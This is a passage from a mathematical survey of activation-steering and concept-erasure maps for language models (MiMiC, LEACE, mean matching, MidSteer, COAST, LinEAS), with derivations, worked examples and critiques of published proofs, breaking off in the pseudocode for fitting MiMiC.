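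$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The test point moves to $(1, 0)$. It started one standard deviation to the right of the source mean, and it ends one standard deviation to the right of the target mean.

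Unlike mean matching, MiMiC moves different source activations by different amounts. Every source activation moves down by 1, but an activation with horizontal coordinate $x$ moves left by $1 + x/2$. The test point moves left by 3, an activation at $x = 0$ moves left by 1, and an activation at $x = -2$ does not move horizontally. The expected squared change is 6 within the source class and 3 over both classes. Halving the horizontal spread makes the source-class average only 1 higher than under mean matching.

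When the axes of the two clouds differ, it is much less obvious why this $W$ is the smallest. Expanding the trace in the earlier formula and replacing $W\Sigma_s W^\top$ with $\Sigma_t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|d\|^2 = \|\mu_t - \mu_s\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_s + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_t - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(W\Sigma_s).$$

Only the last term depends on $W$. The trace $\mathrm{tr}(W\Sigma_s)$ is the sum, over all coordinates, of the covariance between a coordinate's old and new values. So the smallest map is the one that makes this sum as large as the conditions allow.

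The next step is to find all matrices that meet the covariance condition. Define $Q = \Sigma_t^{-1/2}\,W\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}$. The condition holds exactly when $QQ^\top = I$, which means that $Q$ is orthogonal, a rotation or a reflection. The candidates are therefore

$$W = \Sigma_t^{1/2}\,Q\,\Sigma_s^{-1/2} \quad\text{for any orthogonal } Q.$$

Each of these maps whitens the source activations, rotates or reflects them, and then gives them the covariance of the target activations. A rotation or reflection does not change the covariance of whitened activations, so any orthogonal $Q$ satisfies the condition.

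It remains to choose the $Q$ that makes $\mathrm{tr}(W\Sigma_s)$ largest. This trace equals $\mathrm{tr}(QM)$ with $M = \Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_t^{1/2}$. Take the singular value decomposition $M = USV^\top$, in which $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $S$ is diagonal with positive entries $s_i$. Then

$$\mathrm{tr}(QM) = \mathrm{tr}\big(V^\top Q U\, S\big) = \sum_i s_i\,\big(V^\top Q U\big)_{ii} \;\le\; \sum_i s_i,$$

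because no entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1. Equality requires $V^\top Q U = I$, so $Q = VU^\top$ is the only optimal choice. Substituting it, and using $\Sigma_t^{1/2} = \Sigma_s^{-1/2}USV^\top$, gives

$$W = \Sigma_s^{-1/2}\,\big(USU^\top\big)\,\Sigma_s^{-1/2}.$$

The middle factor $USU^\top$ is the positive square root of $MM^\top = \Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_t\Sigma_s^{1/2}$, so this is the MiMiC formula. $W$ is symmetric and positive definite, so it stretches or shrinks the activations along perpendicular axes without rotating or flipping them.

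A simpler recipe is to whiten the source activations and immediately give them the target's shape, which corresponds to $Q = I$. This gives the same map as MiMiC only when the two clouds have the same axes. Suppose the source cloud has variances 4 and 1 along the coordinate axes, and the target cloud is the same ellipse turned by 45 degrees. Changing the covariance then adds 1.00 to the expected squared change with the simpler recipe and about 0.94 with MiMiC. The difference is small here, but MiMiC needs no extra information, since both maps use only the two covariances.

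### A gap in the published proof

Singh and colleagues derive the correct formula, but their proof does not show that it is optimal. They wrongly treat the problem as convex, which would make any solution of the first-order conditions a global minimum. They also incorrectly state that the objective is irrelevant because the constraints alone determine $W$. Singh's 2025 master's thesis, *Theoretical and Empirical Advances in Steering Neural Language Models*, repeats both errors.

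The problem is not convex, even in one dimension. If the source variance is 4 and the target variance is 1, then $W = ½$ and $W = -½$ both meet the covariance condition. Their average, $W = 0$, does not, because it sends all source activations to a single point. In a convex problem, the average of two permitted solutions is always permitted. The proof correctly shows that $W\Sigma_s W^\top$ is a convex function of $W$, but this would make the problem convex only if the covariance had to be at most $\Sigma_t$, rather than equal to it.

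The two-dimensional example shows that the constraints do not determine $W$. If we apply MiMiC and then rotate the steered source activations around the target mean by an angle $\theta$, they still have the target mean and covariance, because the target covariance is the identity. But the expected squared change within the source class becomes $12 - 6\cos\theta$.

| Map applied to source activations | Has the target covariance? | Test point moves to | Expected squared change within the source class | Over both classes |
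|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean matching | no | (2, 0) | 5 | 2.5 |
| MiMiC | yes | (1, 0) | 6 | 3 |
| MiMiC, then a quarter turn | yes | (0, 1) | 12 | 6 |
| MiMiC, then a half turn | yes | (−1, 0) | 18 | 9 |

If the source cloud is Gaussian, the last three maps produce the same distribution of steered activations, but they differ in where they send each activation. A half turn moves activations from the right of the source cloud to the left of the target cloud. This reverses the horizontal coordinate, which may carry information about, for example, the topic of the text. Minimising the distance rules out the half turn.

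The published calculation contains most of what a correct proof needs. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives

$$Z + Z^\top = I - W^{-1},$$

where $Z$ is the Lagrange multiplier for the covariance condition. The left-hand side is symmetric, so $W^{-1}$ and therefore $W$ must be symmetric too. This excludes the quarter turn. It does not exclude the half turn, whose matrix is diagonal with entries −0.5 and −1. In the example, four symmetric matrices meet the covariance condition, one for each choice of signs on the entries 0.5 and 1, and their expected squared changes are 6, 10, 14 and 18. The half turn satisfies the first-order conditions even though it is the most expensive map that meets the constraints. To finish the proof, one has to compare these solutions, or use the argument with singular values from above.

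Mathematicians solved this minimisation problem long before anyone applied it to language models. Jansson and Modin (2023), in *Convergence of the vertical Gradient flow for the Gaussian Monge problem*, describe the set of matrices that meet the covariance condition as a copy of a group of rotations and reflections. Exactly one of these matrices is symmetric positive definite, and it is the unique minimiser. They attribute the result to Brenier, who derived it from the polar decomposition, which splits an invertible matrix into a symmetric positive definite factor and a generalised rotation or reflection. MiMiC uses only the positive definite factor.

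Jansson and Modin also study a process that starts from another matrix in this set and repeatedly changes it in the direction that reduces the distance fastest, while keeping the covariance correct. In the example, this process turns the cloud back towards $\theta = 0$, where the map is MiMiC. According to their theorem, the process reaches the minimiser from every starting matrix with a positive determinant. The half turn is an exception. Its determinant is positive, but the slope of $12 - 6\cos\theta$ is zero at 180 degrees, so a process that starts there stays there. This does not affect the result about the minimiser.

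### The link to optimal transport

Optimal transport is the mathematical study of how to turn one distribution into another with the least effort. The classic example is moving a pile of earth into a new shape. A transport plan specifies how much earth goes from each place to each other place, and the effort is the average squared distance the earth travels. The least possible effort is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. Singh and colleagues call it the earth mover's distance.

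For two Gaussian distributions, the best plan has a closed form. It is the MiMiC map, a result that Singh and colleagues credit to a 1984 paper by Knott and Smith. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, give the cost as

$$\|\mu_s - \mu_t\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_s + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_t - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\Big(\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_t\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

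The terms after the squared distance between the means form the squared Bures metric, a measure of how far apart two covariance matrices are. In the example, these terms come to $5 + 2 - 2 \cdot 3 = 1$. Adding them to the squared distance between the means gives a total of $5 + 1 = 6$, the same as MiMiC's expected squared change.

The transport result is stronger than the derivation above because it compares MiMiC with a wider range of alternatives. A transport plan may be nonlinear, and it may split the activations at one point and send them to different places. For Gaussian classes, no such plan turns the source distribution into the target distribution with a smaller mean squared change than MiMiC does. A Gaussian distribution is also determined by its mean and covariance, so after MiMiC the steered source activations have exactly the same distribution as the target activations, and no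 classifier can tell the two apart.

Mean matching also has a transport interpretation. If the two covariances are equal, the Bures term is zero, $W$ is the identity, and MiMiC becomes a translation by the difference of means. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) and Abdullaev and colleagues both describe ordinary steering vectors this way. Abdullaev and colleagues also argue that difference-of-means steering implicitly assumes that the two classes have the same shape. That criticism is fair if the goal is to turn the whole source distribution into the target distribution, but it does not affect the optimality result for mean matching, which requires only that the steered mean equal the target mean and assumes nothing about the classes' shapes.

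### When the activations are not Gaussian

The derivation of MiMiC used only means and covariances, so whatever the distributions are, the map is still the smallest affine map that gives the source activations the target's mean and covariance. An inequality due to Gelbrich, which *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) describes, extends this result to maps that are not affine. By this inequality, the transport cost between any two distributions is at least the cost between Gaussians with the same respective means and covariances.

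Of all functions, however complicated, that give the source activations the target's mean and covariance, MiMiC makes the smallest expected squared change. For any such function, this change is at least the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the original and steered distributions. By Gelbrich's inequality, that is at least the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between Gaussians with the same means and covariances, and MiMiC's expected squared change equals this Gaussian value. The result assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions beyond full-rank covariances.

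Without the Gaussian assumption, MiMiC no longer guarantees that the steered source activations have the target distribution. *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation* (Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari, 2019) gives a condition under which the guarantee still holds. If some affine map with a symmetric positive definite matrix turns the source distribution into the target distribution, then that map is MiMiC, and it is the optimal transport map. It is optimal because it is the gradient of a convex function, and Brenier proved that such gradients are optimal for squared distance.

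The condition holds when the target cloud is a shifted and stretched copy of the source cloud, whatever its shape. It also holds when both classes belong to the same elliptical family, a set of distributions that resemble Gaussians but may have heavier or lighter tails. But the condition is easy to break. *Quadratically Regularized Optimal Transport* (2026) notes that cutting off the tails of two Gaussians usually makes the optimal map between them non-affine, unless the two cuts correspond under the original affine map.

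An invented example with a single coordinate shows how badly the guarantee can fail. Suppose source activations are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and target activations are −0.5 with probability 80% and 2 with probability 20%. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so MiMiC is the identity and changes nothing. But the classes share no values, so anyone who sees the exact value can always tell them apart. Turning the source distribution into the target distribution requires moving activations by an average squared distance of at least 1, while MiMiC moves them by 0.

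Real activations may well have this structure. Abdullaev and colleagues clustered the last-token activations of two models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and they report that harmful instructions fall into coherent groups. A single mean and covariance would blur these groups together, so the researchers model each class as a mixture of Gaussians. In their theory, they match source clusters with target clusters and use a map of the same form as MiMiC within each matched pair. The best plan of this kind can require a larger overall change to the activations than the best unrestricted plan, but it is much easier to compute.

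More flexible maps are also harder to estimate. Flamary and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that, without assumptions about the form of the map, the error of an estimated transport map may shrink no faster than $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of dimensions. At that rate, halving the error takes $2^d$ times as many examples, which is impractical when $d$ is 4,096. For the affine map they prove a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the error takes only four times as many examples. Their proof assumes that extreme activations are rare, that neither cloud is nearly flat in any direction, and that there are at least as many source examples as dimensions. Even so, the gap between the two rates is a good reason to accept a map that matches only the mean and covariance.

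### Expected bias by neighbours

Even when no linear classifier can detect a concept, activations with the same label may still lie close together. Gonen and Goldberg observed this in 2019 and called it bias by neighbours. Singh and colleagues define an average version of it. Draw two independent source activations $h_s$ and $h_s'$ and one target activation $h_t$. The expected bias by neighbours is

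$$\mathcal{B} = \Big|\, \mathbb{E}\|h_s - h_s'\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\|h_s - h_t\|^2 \,\Big|.$$

It is zero when a source activation is on average as far from other source activations as from target activations. The average squared distance between two independent vectors is the squared distance between their means plus the traces of their covariances, so

$$\mathbb{E}\|h_s - h_s'\|^2 = 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_s, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|h_s - h_t\|^2 = \|\mu_s - \mu_t\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_s + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_t.$$

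After MiMiC, the steered source activations have mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$. Both averages then equal $2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_t$, so their difference is zero. This holds for any distribution with finite variances.

Mean matching comes with no such guarantee, and in the two-dimensional example it makes the measure worse:

| | Average squared distance between two source activations | Between a source and a target activation | Expected bias by neighbours |
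|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| After mean matching | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| After MiMiC | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Before steering, source activations are closer to each other than to target activations. Mean matching centers the wide source cloud on the narrow target cloud, so source activations are now closer to target activations than to each other. Because the definition of bias uses an absolute value, this still counts as bias, even though it is not clustering in the ordinary sense.

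A value of zero is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Combining the two formulas gives

$$\mathcal{B} = \big|\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_s - \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_t - \|\mu_s - \mu_t\|^2\,\big|,$$

which can be zero even when the means differ, if the source cloud is wide enough to compensate. If the source variances in the example were 6 and 1 instead of 4 and 1, the measure would be zero before any steering. And once the means match, equal total variance is enough, so the measure can be zero even if the two clouds are wide in different directions. The quarter turn and the half turn also bring it to zero. The result is therefore a consequence of matching the mean and covariance, and it gives no extra reason to prefer MiMiC to other maps that match them.

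Local clusters can survive because the measure averages over all pairs of activations, and pairs of nearest neighbours are so few that they barely affect the average. In the one-coordinate example, the average squared distance between two source activations is 2, the same as between a source and a target activation, so the expected bias by neighbours is exactly zero. Yet in a large sample, every activation's nearest neighbours all have exactly its value and belong to its class.

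Singh and colleagues acknowledge that local neighbourhoods may still encode bias after MiMiC, and they tested this separately by counting how many of the nearest neighbours of a biography's activation shared its gender label. After MiMiC, about 52% of the 128 nearest neighbours did, as expected by chance in their data.

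## Is plain squared distance the right thing to minimise?

LEACE, mean matching and MiMiC are each optimal only for a particular condition on the new activations and a particular measure of change, and both choices are debatable. Plain squared distance counts a move of length 1 the same in every direction, although a model may be much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. The conditions are stated in terms of means and covariances, which a developer who wants less toxic text cares about only indirectly.

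Changing only the distance often makes no difference. *LEACE* proves that its map makes the smallest change under every inner product, and mean matching has the same property, so reweighting directions cannot improve either map while the condition stays the same.

MiMiC does depend on the distance. Suppose that a displacement $d$ costs $d^\top M d$ instead of $d^\top d$, with

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4.5 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

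In the two-dimensional example, MiMiC followed by a turn of about 5 degrees then minimises the weighted squared distance among maps that give the source activations the target's mean and covariance. The turn sends the test point to (1.00, 0.09) instead of (1, 0), and lowers the weighted squared distance within the source class only slightly, from 28.0 to 27.9.

### Projection and reflection as special cases

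The usual way to erase a concept is to project out the unit-length steering vector $v$, which gives $h - (v^\top h)v$. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that this is the same as LEACE when the activations have mean $\mu = 0$ and covariance $\Sigma = I$. LEACE subtracts $\delta\,w^\top(h-\mu)$ from each activation, where $w$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Under those conditions, $w = \delta/\|\delta\|^2$, so LEACE subtracts exactly the component of $h$ along $\delta$.

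The recipe matches LEACE for every concept only if the activations are centred and vary equally in all directions. For a single concept, it is enough that $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$ and $\mu$ is perpendicular to $\delta$. Jorgensen and colleagues took plain averages over stories and found that real activations are not centred.

In the two-dimensional example, projection still erases the concept, because it sends $\delta$ to zero. But its expected squared change is 4.70, compared with 3.17 for LEACE. Projecting towards the origin instead of the overall mean accounts for 1.25 of the difference, and ignoring the covariance accounts for the other 0.28.

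The recipe for swapping two concepts, $h - 2(v^\top h)v$, has the same weakness. Gaintseva and colleagues therefore derive LEACE-Switch, the smallest affine map that reverses the covariance between the activations and the label:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Ah + b, Z) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, Z).$$

With two classes, this means $A\delta = -\delta$, where LEACE has $A\delta = 0$. Every requirement in the row-by-row derivation of LEACE doubles, and so does the solution:

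$$r(h) = h - 2\,\delta\, w^\top(h - \mu).$$

LEACE-Switch moves every activation twice as far as LEACE does, so the expected squared change is four times as large, 12.7 in the example. The test point moves to (−0.46, −1.23), and the class means (2, 1) and (0, 0) swap. The usual recipe has an expected squared change of 18.8. It sends the source mean to (−2, −1) and leaves the target mean at the origin, so it does not swap the means.

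Even LEACE-Switch swaps the class means only if the classes are equally common. It reflects each class mean through the overall mean, which lies closer to the mean of the larger class. If 10% of the examples are toxic, the toxic mean overshoots the non-toxic mean by $0.8\,\delta$, while the non-toxic mean moves only a fifth of the way towards the toxic one. Swapping is also wrong for suppressing toxicity, because it makes harmless activations more toxic.

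### MidSteer

MidSteer, the more general method that Gaintseva and colleagues propose, uses two labels. $Z_1$ marks the source concept and $Z_2$ the target concept, and a text may have neither. One of their pairs is "horse" and "motorcycle", and most texts are about something else. Write $s = \mathrm{Cov}(h, Z_1)$ and $t = \mathrm{Cov}(h, Z_2)$. The steered activations must vary with the source label as the original ones varied with the target label:

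$$\mathrm{Cov}(Ah + b, Z_1) = \mathrm{Cov}(h, Z_2), \qquad\text{or}\qquad As = t.$$

To find the smallest such map, write $A = I + C$, so that an activation moves by $C(h-\mu)$ and the condition becomes $Cs = t - s$. The $i$-th row $c_i$ of $C$ has to satisfy $c_i^\top s = t_i - s_i$, and it adds $c_i^\top\Sigma\, c_i$ to the expected squared change. This is the same problem as for LEACE with different numbers on the right-hand side, and the solution is

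$$r(h) = h + (t - s)\,\frac{s^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s}.$$

Gaintseva and colleagues prove the result with Lagrange multipliers. Their proof, unlike the published one for MiMiC, can rely on convexity because the condition is linear in $A$. As with LEACE, the same map is the smallest whichever inner product is used.

Setting $t = 0$ gives LEACE. If the two concepts cover all the data, then $Z_2 = 1 - Z_1$ and $t = -s$, so MidSteer becomes LEACE-Switch.

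Whitened coordinates make the behaviour between these cases easier to see. Let $x = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu)$, $v_1 = \Sigma^{-1/2}s$ and $v_2 = \Sigma^{-1/2}t$. Then

$$x' = x + \frac{v_1^\top x}{\|v_1\|^2}\,(v_2 - v_1).$$

The map sends $v_1$ to $v_2$, but it also moves $v_2$ by $c\,(v_2 - v_1)$, where $c = v_1^\top v_2/\|v_1\|^2$. If the two concepts are different, the target mean $v_2$ therefore stays in place only if $v_1$ and $v_2$ are orthogonal. When $c$ is positive, which seems plausible for related concepts such as dogs and cats, the map pushes the target mean further from the source, and when $c$ is negative, it pulls the target mean towards the source. Even in the orthogonal case, an individual target activation still moves if it has a component along $v_1$.

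The number $c$ also determines how well a linear classifier can still distinguish the two concepts, because the map multiplies $v_2 - v_1$ by $c$. A swap has $c = -1$, which reverses the difference. In the orthogonal case $c = 0$, so the difference disappears, and two equally common concepts end up with the same mean.

If the concepts are not equally common, the source mean does not land on the target mean. For example, if the target concept is ten times as common as the source concept, the covariance $t$ is ten times as large relative to the target mean's distance from the overall mean. The source mean therefore lands in the right direction but ten times as far out as the target mean. Counting both concepts as equally common when estimating $s$ and $t$ avoids this.

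MidSteer also needs the source concept to be linearly readable at the chosen layer. If $s = 0$, LEACE leaves the activations unchanged, but no affine map can turn a covariance of zero into a nonzero $t$. If $s$ is small, the formula's denominator is also small, so the map can move activations far.

Gaintseva and colleagues present MidSteer as a directed switch, but their condition doesn't restrict the target activations. If we add the restriction $At = t$ and repeat the derivation, the expected squared change grows by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between $v_1$ and $v_2$. At $\rho = 0.9$ the change is about five times as large. If the concepts cover all the data, $\rho = -1$ and no map meets both conditions.

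The same trade-off arises in erasure. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that a linear map that removes one direction and exactly preserves another must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, an eraser that achieves linear guardedness while preserving the covariance between the activations and a task label such as profession. The smallest map that does both moves the activations $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as far as LEACE in squared distance, where $\rho$ now compares the concept with the task.

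MidSteer multiplies $C$ by a steering strength $\beta$. Each strength is optimal under the condition that the covariance with the source label becomes $s + \beta(t-s)$. This condition changes with $\beta$, so optimality does not help a developer choose the strength. Gaintseva and colleagues try strengths up to 5, at which the covariance becomes $5t - 4s$.

### Making some directions more expensive

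Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, change the distance instead, to limit unintended changes in properties other than the one being steered. They represent each such property as a direction $f$, so a move $\Delta$ changes it by $f^\top\Delta$. The average squared change over these directions is $\Delta^\top\,\mathbb{E}[ff^\top]\,\Delta$, which is proportional to plain squared distance if the directions are spread evenly around the space.

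Nobody has a complete list of the directions a model uses. Nguyen and colleagues replace $\mathbb{E}[ff^\top]$ with the second-moment matrix of activations from ordinary text, $M = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$. Their reasoning is that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, so $M$ gives more weight to directions that appear often or strongly, and it also reflects which ones appear together. The cost of a move becomes

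$$\Delta^\top M \Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[(h^\top\Delta)^2\big],$$

which is the average squared dot product between the move and an ordinary activation. $M$ equals $\Sigma + \mu\mu^\top$, so moves along the common offset of the activations are expensive too.

Suppose that steering has to lower the dot product with a direction $v$ by an amount $a$. The cheapest move minimises $\Delta^\top M\Delta$ subject to $v^\top\Delta = -a$. At the minimum, the gradient $2M\Delta$ is a multiple of $v$, so $\Delta$ is a multiple of $M^{-1}v$. The condition fixes the multiple:

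$$\Delta = -\,a\,\frac{M^{-1}v}{v^\top M^{-1}v}.$$

The matrix at the start of this section is the second-moment matrix of the two-dimensional example. Let $v = (2, 1)$, and let $a = 5$ be the amount by which the plain difference-of-means shift lowers the dot product.

| Shift | Move | Length | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, along $v$ | (−2, −1) | 2.24 | 23.5 |
| Weighted, along $M^{-1}v$ | (−1.54, −1.92) | 2.46 | 22.1 |

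The weighted shift is longer but costs about 6% less. It relies more on the vertical coordinate, in which ordinary activations are smaller.

This saving is possible only because the condition is weaker than mean matching, since it fixes a single dot product rather than every coordinate of the mean. The weighted shift sends the source mean to (0.46, −0.92) instead of (0, 0), so a linear classifier can still separate the classes.

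The weighted shift also loses the worst-case guarantee that EleutherAI derived for the difference of means. Suppose the model's own concept is the score $2h_1 - 3h_2$, which is higher on average in the source class. The plain shift lowers this score by 1, as intended, but the weighted shift raises it by 2.7. The weighted shift is the better choice only if a developer trusts that $v$ is the right direction and that $M$ measures damage.

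Nguyen and colleagues do not use this formula directly, because they also keep the length of the activation fixed. They scale $h$ and the steering direction $d$ to length 1 and look for a new activation $x$, also of length 1, with a required cosine $d^\top x = \alpha$. The first-order conditions then give

$$x = (M + \lambda I)^{-1}(Mh - \nu d),$$

where $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are the multipliers for the length and the cosine. Without the length constraint $\lambda$ is zero, and $x - h$ is a multiple of $M^{-1}d$, in agreement with the derivation above. With the constraint, someone has to find $\lambda$ numerically for each activation.

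Their method, COAST, instead starts with the plain rotation of $h$ towards $d$ that reaches the required cosine. It then moves the result along the set of permitted activations in the direction that lowers the weighted objective fastest. If $M$ is a multiple of the identity, this rotation is already optimal. COAST needs no label at run time. However, it scales the required cosine by how strongly the activation already aligns with $d$, so an activation perpendicular to $d$ does not move.

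Nguyen and colleagues claim that a continuous version of this search always reaches the global minimum, but a three-dimensional example contradicts the theorem. Take

$$h = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad d = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \alpha = 0.8, \quad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The search starts at (0.6, 0, 0.8), where the weighted objective is 0.464. It stays there because every nearby permitted activation has a higher value. But the activation (−0.6, 0, 0.8) is also permitted, and its value is only 0.128. The published proof omits the restriction that the component along $d$ must not change, so it treats the search as free to move over a sphere in the full space.

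The error matters little for how they run COAST, since they take only one step per activation and the theorem would not cover that anyway. They also claim that a single step of the size they use never increases the weighted cost. But their bound on the step size leaves out the curvature of the set of permitted activations, which is a sphere of radius $\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$. When the required cosine is close to 1 or −1, this sphere is small and a step can overshoot. For example, keep the same $d$ and take

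$$h = \begin{pmatrix} 0.141 \\ 0 \\ 0.99 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \alpha = -0.99, \quad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The objective is 1.96 for the plain rotation, and one step with their step size of 0.3 raises it to 2.23. Only a small enough step is certain not to raise it.

### Measuring the change in the model's predictions

A large second moment shows that activations are often large in a direction, not that the model's output depends on it. Two other papers measure the change in the output itself, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token distributions before and after steering. For small changes this divergence is approximately quadratic. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) applies this just before the unembedding matrix, where a move $\Delta$ costs approximately

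$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_{w\sim p}\big(u_w^\top\Delta\big),$$

half the variance of the logit changes when tokens follow the original distribution. Raising all logits equally costs nothing, and changing the logits of very unlikely tokens costs little.

*FishBack* (2026) carries this measure back to a middle layer and derives a shift proportional to $M^{-1}q$, where $q$ is the concept direction at that layer. This is the same formula as before, except that $M$ now comes from the model's predictions. The paper also separates side effects from the intended change by comparing the two distributions only over tokens outside the concept.

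This measure is closer to what developers care about, but it is accurate only for small moves. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* notes that the approximation can overestimate or underestimate the true divergence. In the two-token example from the first section, an insult has a logit of −4 and a harmless word has a logit of 0. If the insult's logit changes by 3 in either direction, the approximation gives 0.079, but the true divergence is 0.037 if the logit falls and 0.241 if it rises. The matrix also depends on the preceding text, so a single matrix for all contexts has to be an average.

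### Fitting the target distribution one coordinate at a time

Another group of methods reverses the roles of objective and condition. MiMiC requires a match with the target's mean and covariance and minimises the movement. Linear-AcT and LinEAS restrict the form of the map and minimise the remaining mismatch. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, describe both. At each layer, the map scales and shifts every coordinate separately:

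$$h_j' = \omega_j h_j + b_j.$$

With 4,096 coordinates, this takes 8,192 numbers per layer, compared with almost 17 million for a full matrix and shift. The maps are therefore much easier to estimate from a few dozen examples, too few to give MiMiC a full-rank covariance.

The mismatch is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the steered source values and the target values of each coordinate. In one dimension this is easy to compute. With $n$ values from each class, sort both lists, pair them by rank and average the squared differences. For a single layer, the best increasing affine map is therefore an ordinary regression of the sorted target values $y_{(i)}$ on the sorted source values $x_{(i)}$:

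$$\omega = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_{(i)}, y_{(i)})}{\mathrm{Var}(x_{(i)})}, \qquad b = \bar y - \omega\,\bar x.$$

The regression always matches the means. It also matches the variances if the target values are a shifted and stretched copy of the source values, as they are for two Gaussians. Otherwise it leaves the variance below the target's to get a closer fit. MiMiC changes nothing in the earlier one-coordinate example, where source values were −1 or 1 and target values were −0.5 or 2. The regression gives $\omega = ½$ and $b = 0$, which lowers the mismatch from 1 to 0.75 but leaves the source values with a quarter of the target's variance.

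Treating coordinates separately ignores how they vary together. In the two-dimensional example, the result is still the same as MiMiC because both clouds are aligned with the coordinate axes. But if the target cloud is the source ellipse turned by 45 degrees, as before, its coordinates have a correlation of 0.6. The steered source coordinates remain uncorrelated, because scaling and shifting them separately cannot create a correlation.

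Minimising the mismatch also does not penalise how far activations move. If a coordinate's distribution is symmetric, a map that stretches and reverses it fits the target as well as one that only stretches it. This reversal is much like the half turn that MiMiC's objective ruled out, and the closed form above avoids it because it allows only increasing maps.

According to Rodríguez and colleagues, Linear-AcT fits each layer separately in closed form. Steering several layers at once can therefore overshoot the target. If nothing between two layers changes the activations, both maps learn to shift the source mean by (−2, −1). The first map brings it to the target mean, and the second moves it the same distance again. Linear-AcT can reduce the problem by fitting layers in order, applying the earlier maps before fitting the next one. But it still fits each map without accounting for that map's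 effects on later layers.

LinEAS fits the maps at all layers together by gradient descent. It runs source texts through the model with every map in place, runs target texts through the unchanged model, and minimises the sum of the mismatches over all coordinates and layers. An optional penalty pulls each scale $\omega_j$ towards 1 and each shift $b_j$ towards 0, both individually and for whole layers. With a strong enough penalty, the maps leave many coordinates or entire layers exactly as they were.

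This loses the closed-form solution and the proof. The maps interact through the model's nonlinear layers, so gradient descent may not find the best solution. Minimising the total loss can also worsen the match at one layer to improve it at another, so even equal means are no longer guaranteed. Both methods fit their maps only to source activations but apply them to all text, so nothing limits how far harmless activations move.

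### Objectives and guarantees compared

The guarantees below assume exact means and covariances, with full rank where a formula needs an inverse.

| Method | What it minimises | Condition | True label or gate at run time? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Expected squared change | Zero covariance with the label | No | Smallest affine map for every inner product; linear guardedness |
| Mean matching | Expected squared change | Source mean equals target mean | Yes | Smallest map of any kind for every inner product; linear guardedness |
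| MiMiC | Expected squared change | Source mean and covariance equal the target's | Yes | Smallest map of any kind for plain squared distance; identical distributions if both classes are Gaussian |
| LEACE-Switch | Expected squared change | Covariance with the label changes sign | No | Smallest affine map for every inner product; exchanges the means if the classes are equally common |
| MidSteer | Expected squared change | Covariance with the source label becomes the target's | No | Smallest affine map for every inner product; target mean stays in place only if $v_1$ and $v_2$ are orthogonal |
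| Second-moment-weighted shift | Squared change weighted by $M$ | Fixed change along one direction | Only to spare non-source activations | Cheapest move for the chosen $M$; no linear guardedness |
| COAST | Squared change weighted by $M$ | Fixed length and fixed cosine with one direction | No | A small enough step costs no more than a plain rotation; the published step size does not ensure this |
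| Linear-AcT | Mismatch with the target, for each coordinate and layer | Separate affine map for each coordinate | No | Best increasing fit at each layer taken alone |
| LinEAS | Total mismatch over all layers, plus an optional penalty | Separate affine map for each coordinate | No | None |

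## How is such a map fitted and applied in a running model?

The formulas for these maps treat the means and covariances as known, but in practice a developer has to estimate them from a finite sample of texts. The developer also has to make three choices that the optimality results don't determine: where in the network to record activations, how to estimate the covariances, and which activations to steer once the model is running.

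The pseudocode below fits MiMiC and applies it with a gate. Replacing `W` with the identity matrix gives mean matching, which needs no covariances.

```
FIT (once)
  for each labelled text:
      run the model, store the activation h at layer L, last token
  split the activations into a fitting set and a held-out set
  m_s, m_t = means of the source and target class (fitting set)
  C_s, C_t = their covariances, each plus lambda * identity
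  R = C_s^(1/2)
  W = R^(-1) (R C_t R)^(1/2) R^(-1)
  b = m_t - W m_s
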